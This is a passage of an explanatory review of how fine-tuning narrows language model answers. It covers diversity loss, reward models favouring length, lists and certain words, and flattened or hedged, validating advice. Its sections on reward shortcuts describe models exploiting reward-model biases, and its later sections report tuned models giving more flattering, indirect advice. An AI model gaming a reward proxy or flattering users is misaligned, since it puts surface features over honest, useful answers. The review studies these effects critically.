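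The narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. Majority voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve. But on a set of algebra problems where two models both started at about 49%, the one with twice the diversity among correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

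### New words, same meaning

Answers can grow more varied in wording while they converge in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers, adjusted for length. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

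They also calculated an "effective number" of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge still preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Repetition inside a single answer also lowers the score for varied wording. Base models often get stuck repeating a few sentences, as davinci did in the tests for *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, so some of the rise in the score may just mean that the tuned model doesn't get stuck. Wording also doesn't always become more varied, since the score on GSM8K fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think. Still, the story results confirm the commenter's point in the forum dispute, because a measure of wording alone would have shown no collapse.

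### Contested questions

On subjects where reasonable people disagree, a fall in variety could mean that certain opinions have disappeared. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, both finished models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. By the end of SFT, Think had already lost 75 of those 78 percentage points and Instruct had lost 65.

| Task | Think retained | Instruct retained | RL-Zero retained |
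|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 20 | 18 | 94 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 21 | 33 | 99 |
| Values and controversies (PRISM) | 22 | 22 | 95 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30 | 45 | 95 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| Harder geometry (MATH-Geometry) | 62 | 51 | 92 |

The figures are percentages of the base model's semantic diversity. Think lost slightly more diversity on one-sentence news summaries than on value-laden tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the value-laden losses as its steepest. Few people would worry about less diverse news summaries. The drop on PRISM is large, but such drops are not specific to controversial questions.

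It's also unclear how much of the lost diversity consisted of opinions. A base model may continue a question with a forum thread or wander off the subject, which also counts as diversity. On PRISM prompts, the judge preferred the tuned models' answers more than 90% of the time. Unlike the mathematics problems, these questions have no answer key, so nobody can separate lost mistakes from lost viewpoints.

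Another measure comes closer to capturing differences of opinion, using a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The score is 0 if the answers all imply each other, 1 if they are neutral on average, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. So Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, even though their meanings had become much more alike. Instruct's answers agreed slightly more than they contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or just inconsistency. They also note that none of their measures identifies which perspectives are gone.

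### Earlier studies and another model

Karouzos and colleagues recount that earlier researchers disagreed about which stage of training narrows the answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In 2025, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety in story writing dropped most at DPO, while Dang and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT.

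These results may be compatible, because the studies used different models, data and tasks. Even within the Olmo 3 family, answers can narrow most during SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, depending on the lineage and the task.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, examined the older OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters, after each of its stages. They drew ten answers per prompt and measured variety without embeddings. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, predicts each answer after processing the other nine. If the others make it easy to predict, the answers are alike. Their score is:

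D = C · a_n

The term a_n measures how surprising the last answer still is after the other nine, in bits per byte of text, averaged over random orderings of the ten. C measures how plausible each answer is on its own, which keeps random noise from counting as variety. The best version of this test correctly sorted 85% of sets of texts that people had written to be similar or different, compared with 90% for a method based on embeddings. This mildly supports the kind of measure that Karouzos and colleagues chose.

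| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150 general instructions) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts that invite variety) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Variety fell at every stage on both sets of prompts. SFT accounts for about 76% of the total loss on the first set and 63% on the second, and RLVR accounts for very little on either. This pattern resembles Think's more than Instruct's, except that reinforcement learning didn't restore any variety.

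### The effect of the chat template

Part of the first drop in the OLMo 2 results could come from the chat template rather than from SFT. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare prompt but gave the tuned models the same prompt inside a chat template.

Templates seem to matter. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Yun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Format* that templates themselves cause diversity collapse. Janus had noticed something similar years earlier in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 chose random numbers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci did, but putting the same code into a chat largely undid the improvement. Question-and-answer prompts and instructions were also among the most likely to produce near-identical answers. Šekrst's small tuned models, described earlier, went back towards base-model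 text without their templates.

If training has tied a narrow range of answers to a particular format, the weights and the template are both responsible. A base model hasn't learned that association, and a tuned model may give more varied answers when the prompt doesn't look like a chat. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the tuned model from each stage with and without its template. Otherwise, a comparison with the base model will tend to exaggerate how much SFT changed the model's answers in general, although it may describe quite accurately what chatbot users get.

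### Do different models give the same answers?

A model can give the same answer repeatedly while other models give different ones. One chatbot might always tell the joke about the mugged coffee while another always tells a different joke. The measures described so far can't show whether different models give similar answers, because they only compare answers from the same model. Think and Instruct ended up with similar amounts of variety, but Think's answers could still be quite different from Instruct's.

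The best-known work on convergence between models is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues report that it found very similar answers from tuned models across many families and sizes. They also cite Wright and colleagues (2026), who found that language models produce less varied output than a basic web search.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of the similarity between chatbots' answers. If several developers fine-tune on answers from the same few models, as Olmo 3's developers did with OpenAI's GPT models, their chatbots should tend to give the same answers. Typicality bias could have a similar effect even if developers don't train on other models' answers, since base models trained on much the same web text will tend to assign high probability to the same answers. Comparing chatbots fine-tuned on answers from different models would help to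 separate these explanations.

### Why the stages don't settle the cause

Each stage changes both the training method and the data. Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods, so the differences between them must come from something else. Data is the obvious candidate, but the two models also entered DPO in different states and with different preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues think that the state of the model matters more than the pairs, because Think had little variety left to remove. Giving both models the same pairs would test this, but they haven't done so. In most of the paper, they make the careful claim that the loss of variety "co-varies" with the data. In the abstract, they claim that data composition determines it, which the experiment can't establish.

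Karouzos and colleagues' claim that data affects when variety is lost, but not how much, is also open to doubt. They base it on both lineages finishing with about a third of the base model's variety, but Instruct is descended from Think's SFT model, so the two aren't independent examples. They also suggest that dropping the KL penalty could preserve more variety, and point to RL-Zero. But the Think and Instruct lineages had no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning either, and Think gained 4 points while Instruct lost 5. RL-Zero's lack of SFT and DPO is a better explanation for its greater variety.

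Neither Olmo study can rule out that RLHF in its original form narrows the answers, because neither includes a stage that trains against a reward model built from human comparisons. The work of Kirk and colleagues is more direct evidence about that method.

Finally, the stage at which variety disappears may not be the stage that caused the loss. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had already been through reinforcement learning when they generated the examples for Think. SFT on their answers can pass on any narrowing from their own training, and the loss will then appear at the SFT stage. Similarly, text-davinci-002 learned by imitation, but from samples that human raters had picked. Researchers could check for this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on answers from people and another on the same number of answers from tuned models, then comparing how much variety each copy retains.

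## Why do tuned models favour long answers, lists and certain words?

As a model's answers become more alike, they also get longer, use more lists with bold labels, and use some words far more often than human writers do. Developers rarely intend to reward these habits. Most explanations start with the reward model, which estimates what raters liked from a record of which answers they chose.

### How a reward model learns a shortcut

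Suppose that raters want thorough advice about the barking dog, and that thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model could predict most of their choices by recognising good advice, but it could do nearly as well by counting words, which is far easier to learn. The two methods agree on most ordinary pairs of answers, so a developer who checks only how often the reward model matches the raters may not notice which method it has learned. The methods would disagree about an answer that repeats one thin suggestion for three paragraphs, because raters would mark it down while a model that counts words would give it a high score.

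Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounder, a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. When they scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, scores rose strongly with length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions fit the same choices, however many are collected, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look the same as one that contributes to it.

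Reinforcement learning then trains the model to rely on the shortcut, because adding a paragraph is easier than giving better advice. When β is low, even a small reward bonus for a surface feature can make it appear in most answers, whether or not it helps the user.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent progress came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical forum answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a model was prompted to write both a better and a worse reply. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

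| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

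To calculate the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards hardly rose within bins, though they should have if training had improved the answers in ways other than length.

In the first two rows, WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. Its confidence stayed low on most of them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, raters had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A small number of easy examples had apparently taught it to favour length. When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT data so that length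 no longer predicted the winner, the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, not much better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after rebalancing.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as normal RLHF against the SFT model, and they conclude that RLHF's improvements are largely due to length. The WebGPT figures don't fit that conclusion very well. The model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average, only 18 more than the SFT model and about half as many as the normal RLHF model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Something besides length must have affected the judge's choices. Singhal and colleagues suggest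 that the KL penalty made the model fill the extra space with description, since repetition would have taken it further from the SFT model. The judge, a simulation of human raters built from OpenAI models, may also have a length bias of its own. The evidence that training raised the reward mostly through length is stronger than the evidence that length explains why people like the results.

Later measurements are more mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers wordier without changing their content. Reward models and chatbots acting as judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

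Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest of the five, built on a network called DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was short but much better when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answer, sometimes ranking the shorter wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

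Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, which is the closest match to the second row of the table. The average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.10. The prompts and answering models differ from those of 2023, so we can't calculate an exact rate of decline from the two studies, but open reward models evidently depend on length much less than they did. Commercial developers don't publish their reward models. Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the answers became shorter but also more confident, and less accurate on trivia questions.

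### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting works in much the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 chatbot comparisons by ordinary users. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 showed the same tendencies as a judge, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the users did not.

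Preferred answers may contain more lists only because better answers contain more lists. To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a given feature and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no format bias would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
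| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, with a tie counted as half a win. Four of the five models strongly favoured bold text, but the figures for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. This spread suggests that the biases come more from each model's training data than from any general rule about good formatting. For FsfairX and Zephyr-Beta, Zhang and colleagues found that the biases broadly matched patterns in the models' training data.

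They then tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour lists and bold text. They removed every example with either feature from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, with the list version always labelled as preferred. Adding 0.14% of extra data raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% of extra data raised it from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset held at most about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

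After the removal, the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and they all favoured the same format. The two answers in each pair differed only in whether they used a list. A hundred such pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both winning and losing answers. But the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong format bias even when raters have no strong preference.

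Language models trained against these reward models used more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model trained on the cleaned dataset, possibly because the starting model already used a lot of formatting. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds added more.

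Some of the preference for lists comes from people, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. In tests with rewritten answers, the preference models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The two percentages come from different pairs, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much training magnified the preference. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about lists only about 15% of the time, compared with more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. A reward model that favours lists may therefore be quite close to its raters' taste, and closer than one that favours jargon.

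### Words such as "nuanced"

Readers began noticing words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific papers soon after ChatGPT appeared. A high count alone doesn't show that a word is overused, because some subjects require certain words. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, recommends comparing a model's text with writing for a similar purpose and audience.

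Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made two such comparisons. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were common, and gave the first half of each to the base version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and to Instruct, which Meta had tuned for chat. Each model continued the abstracts, producing more than 2 million words in total. They then used GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and stray comments.

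| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The largest percentage increases are unreliable. The base model's rate of 0.6 uses per million for "nuanced" is about one use in a text of this size, so a second use would have halved the increase of more than 8,000%. "Radar" is on the list because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct kept to the subject. The overall pattern is much more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier researchers identified as typical of chatbots.

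Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded any version that contained one of the 21 most notorious chatbot words, such as "realm", because raters might recognise them. They scored each remaining version by adding up its words' increases from Base to Instruct, then chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

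The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. They excluded almost half, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time.

If people were choosing at random, a result this far from 50% would have a probability of less than 1 in 100, according to a chi-square test. But the test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same average, 0.524, which they report as highly significant, but they tested it against zero instead of 0.5, the value expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average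 is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. That isn't significant by the usual standard, so the experiment only weakly supports a preference.

However, participants seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Its use had risen so much that a single occurrence added 8.3 to a version's score, more than the average total for a word-heavy abstract. People chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off, as seems to have happened with "delve", but they hadn't planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

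A preference of 52.4%, if real, could lead to heavy overuse of a word, though it looks far too small to explain one becoming twenty or eighty times as common. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points. If a reward model learned exactly that lead, and training reached the optimum with β at 0.1, the odds of a word-heavy abstract would rise 2.6-fold, turning an even split into 72% to 28%. With β at 0.01, they would rise about 15,000-fold. Raters needn't care much about the words, as long as their preference is consistent enough for the reward model to detect across many comparisons. The calculation doesn't show that this happened in Llama, where training surely stopped short of the optimum.

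The comparison between Base and Instruct doesn't isolate preference tuning either, because Meta also trained Instruct on example dialogues, tool use and safety. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the most plausible source of word overuse, since none of these other steps is known to cause it. But SFT on the example dialogues could easily have the same effect if they came from older chatbots. Repeating the word counts on the saved training stages of a model from the OLMo family, which Juzek and Ward mention as a good option for further work, would show when the overuse begins.

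If raters do favour these words, the reason is also uncertain. Raters tend to be young, so they may prefer words that are gaining popularity, and nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. Raters may also treat a learned-sounding word as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. Another popular theory is that the words are more common in the English of the countries where raters live, but Juzek and Ward report that follow-up work hasn't supported it.

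Some kinds of wording measurably affect reward models' scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that was typical of particular language models. For individual models, the correlation between score and typicality ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This is another way one model's style can pass to the next, even if no rater ever preferred it.

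### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders usually have to infer what a commercial reward model favoured. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account from a developer that could look at the rewards directly. Several OpenAI models had begun regularly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff weren't especially alarmed until use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

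The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without that personality.

The system prompt could account for part of that difference, but OpenAI also suspected the training, which had used a separate reward signal to teach models the Nerdy style. Staff compared reinforcement-learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, or how many datasets it audited. An output that mentions a goblin is also likely to be more playful in general,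 so the reward may have favoured the word because it tends to appear in the style OpenAI wanted. If so, using the word would be a shortcut to a higher score, as writing a longer answer is.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. In an invented example, mentions might rise from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

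Mentions of goblins then entered the SFT data. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning makes a model use a rewarded word more often, some of its outputs become SFT examples, and training on those examples makes the word more likely still. When staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction to suppress those words to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

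OpenAI was reporting on itself, and nobody outside the company can check the data. It chose which figures to publish, and most of them are percentages without the underlying counts. It also doesn't describe the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. The fall in mentions after the Nerdy personality was retired is weak evidence about the reward, because that personality produced two-thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have cut them sharply even if the weights had stayed the same. The increase in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had got into the weights, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the SFT data.

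### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model, an open model whose training data outsiders can search. More than half of the 20,000 stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "keeper", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

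Hamilton and Mimno then looked for a source of these words. The next table shows how often two of them occur per million words in different text collections, including the data for OLMo 3.

| Text | Elias | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 generated stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007 to 2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

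Neither novels nor web fiction could have made the name Elias so common. It is more frequent in the post-training stories, but the models still used it about 46 times as often as it appears there. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words, but fewer must be about lighthouse keepers, because the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". Many of the other stories are fan fiction or contain adult content.

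The share of stories with one of the words rises through the stages of training, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Preference tuning may have favoured the lighthouse, but these figures don't establish it because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would have had no reason to favour them. A simple comparison of the preferred and rejected answers would show whether the preference data rewards these words at all.

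Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency can't explain the pattern. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves Elias as a safe choice, but they didn't test this. Frequency may explain more than they allow, though. Someone who asks for fan fiction usually names the characters, while "Write a story" doesn't specify any. The relevant figure is how often Elias appears in answers to open requests like that one, rather than in all stories, and they don't report it. If he is common in those answers, a low β or typicality bias could sharpen that tendency enough to explain the pattern.

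Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but they didn't train a model without those documents to see whether Elias would disappear. They also searched the data of only one of their four models, since the developers of the other three don't publish theirs. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) therefore overstate the tracing when they describe it, in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

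Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that when they banned the most common names, the models started to repeat other names instead. So the 3,053 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data may explain why its favourite name is Elias, but they probably don't explain why it has a favourite. Retraining OLMo without those stories would help to test this. If a new name became just as dominant, the cause of having a favourite would lie in the training method or in the rest of the data.

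## Do tuned models give sanitised answers?

People who call a chatbot's answers sanitised usually mean that they show less emotion, hedge more, take fewer positions or leave out more contested detail than the question or source text warrants. Researchers can test these four claims separately. A fair test compares a tuned model with its own base or SFT version, since the base model may have been just as bland. Such comparisons give some support to the claims about emotion and hedging. They also show tuned models becoming warmer and more agreeable, which doesn't fit the idea that tuning makes everything neutral.

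### Emotion in summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clearly positive or negative tone. After SFT, they trained some copies with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. Their main measure is the variance of those scores, which is low when the summaries have a similar tone.

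| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Reduction from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 0.210 | none |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | 65% |

Krasitskii and colleagues report a 30% to 40% reduction for PPO. None of the three settings falls in that range, although their average is 40%.

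Low variance doesn't necessarily mean neutrality, because uniformly gloomy summaries would also score low. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of summaries for neutrality, with lower scores meaning more neutral, and gave the SFT versions an average of 3.4 and the RLHF versions 2.1. The paper doesn't define the scale or say whether the annotators knew which model had written each summary. The distance between the sentiment distributions of the summaries and the original texts, where 0 means identical, was 0.082 for SFT and 0.145 for PPO with β at 0.1, so the PPO summaries reflected the sentiment of their sources less accurately.

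The tuned summaries also shared slightly more wording with the reference summaries, so they lost feeling without an obvious loss of content. Some readers may prefer a calm summary of a furious post.

### Why the KL penalty is an unlikely cause

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the neutral tone, because variance fell as β rose. But a higher β should normally keep the model closer to its SFT version, which had a variance of 0.210. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 instead moved variance further from that figure, from 0.184 to 0.073. The DPO results have the same reversed pattern.

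This is technically possible, since variance needn't change smoothly with β. But two models with a very small KL divergence assign similar probabilities to any group of summaries, including the emotional ones, so the lost variance would have to return at some higher value of β.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, and that emotional words tend to be rare. But the penalty applies to words that have become more probable than they were under the reference model, however rare they are. Suppose the SFT model uses "furious" in 10% of its summaries of a post. A tuned model that also uses it in 10% incurs no penalty for the word. If the reward model pushes that share down to 2%, the penalty works against the change. A reward model that prefers calm summaries is therefore a more likely cause.

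The equations here multiply the penalty by β, but the figures would make sense if β stood for the strength of optimisation, as it does in some papers. Measuring how far each model had moved from its SFT version would show whether someone had mislabelled the settings.

Another argument for the penalty uses an attribution method that divides training's effect on each emotional word among the parts of the objective. Krasitskii and colleagues say that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative effect, but their table shows that 82% of the penalty's own effect was negative, compared with 58% for the reward and 75% for clipping (PPO's limit on each update). These percentages don't show which part had the largest effect overall.

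Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) do estimate the penalty's share of all suppression in a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, putting it at 62%. However, they also report variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three values of β, while reusing 0.210 and 0.121 in other tables. They don't explain why the scales differ.

Both papers say that tuning flattens summaries more in languages such as Finnish and Hungarian, where word endings carry more of the meaning. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, however, variance after RLHF was lowest in English (0.121, compared with 0.163 in Finnish and 0.175 in Hungarian), so by this measure the English summaries were the most neutral. The companion paper supports the claim better, because variance fell from source text to tuned summary by 25% in English, 36% in Finnish and 38% in Hungarian. But the researchers had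 machine-translated the texts, and they compared the summaries with the sources, not with SFT summaries, so translation or summarising itself could explain some of the difference.

The best evidence for their explanation is an experiment in which they relaxed the KL penalty for emotional words only. Variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how much they relaxed it, which recovered 42% to 52% of the loss. This result is puzzling too, because relaxing the penalty gives the reward model more influence over those words. If the reward model had made them less likely, the summaries should have become even more neutral.

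The human ratings and the lower variance are reasonable evidence that preference tuning made these summaries flatter, but it is still unclear why. Someone else should repeat the experiment because so many of the figures are inconsistent.

### Enthusiasm and sympathy

Tuning can also make a model's answers more uniformly positive. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B each invent 100 customers and write their reviews of a coffee machine. He scored the reviews with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The base model's reviews scored between −0.75 and +0.97, while nearly all of the chat model's scored close to +1.

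The chat model's reviews were also about four times as long. VADER adds up the scores of emotional words, then converts the total to its scale, so long reviews tend to get extreme scores. But length would push a negative review towards −1, so it can't explain why the chat model wrote almost no negative ones. The variance of the chat model's scores would be very low, even though its reviews are far from neutral.

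Tuned models also express more sympathy when they give advice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). One test, ELEPHANT, includes requests for advice and Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by other users that they had. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the user's feelings. In all three models, validation rose sharply after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

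In the dog example, "That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you're losing sleep" would count as validation. A tuned model might therefore remove the anger when it summarises a post about the dog but add sympathy when it advises the person who wrote the post, so "less emotion" is too broad a description of both changes.

### Hedging

ELEPHANT also measures indirectness, meaning that an answer avoids direct guidance. An example is "You might reflect on whether a conversation feels right for you" instead of "Talk to your neighbour". Indirectness also jumped at SFT in all three model families that Yang and colleagues tested, and preference tuning added little.

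One average combines indirectness, validation and acceptance of the user's framing. It was 41% to 53% for the base models, 75% to 84% after SFT and 74% to 87% for the finished models. This is good evidence that tuned models give less direct advice than base models, with two reservations. The base models received a plain question-and-answer prompt, while the tuned ones received a chat template, so the format may have contributed. Also, GPT-4o judged whether answers were indirect, which is different from counting words such as "may" and "perhaps".

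Whether preference tuning adds such qualifiers depends on the preference data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful advice, also trained one on a control dataset in which the preferred answers were longer and more hedged. The correlation between that model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards. In the harmful datasets, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedging words.

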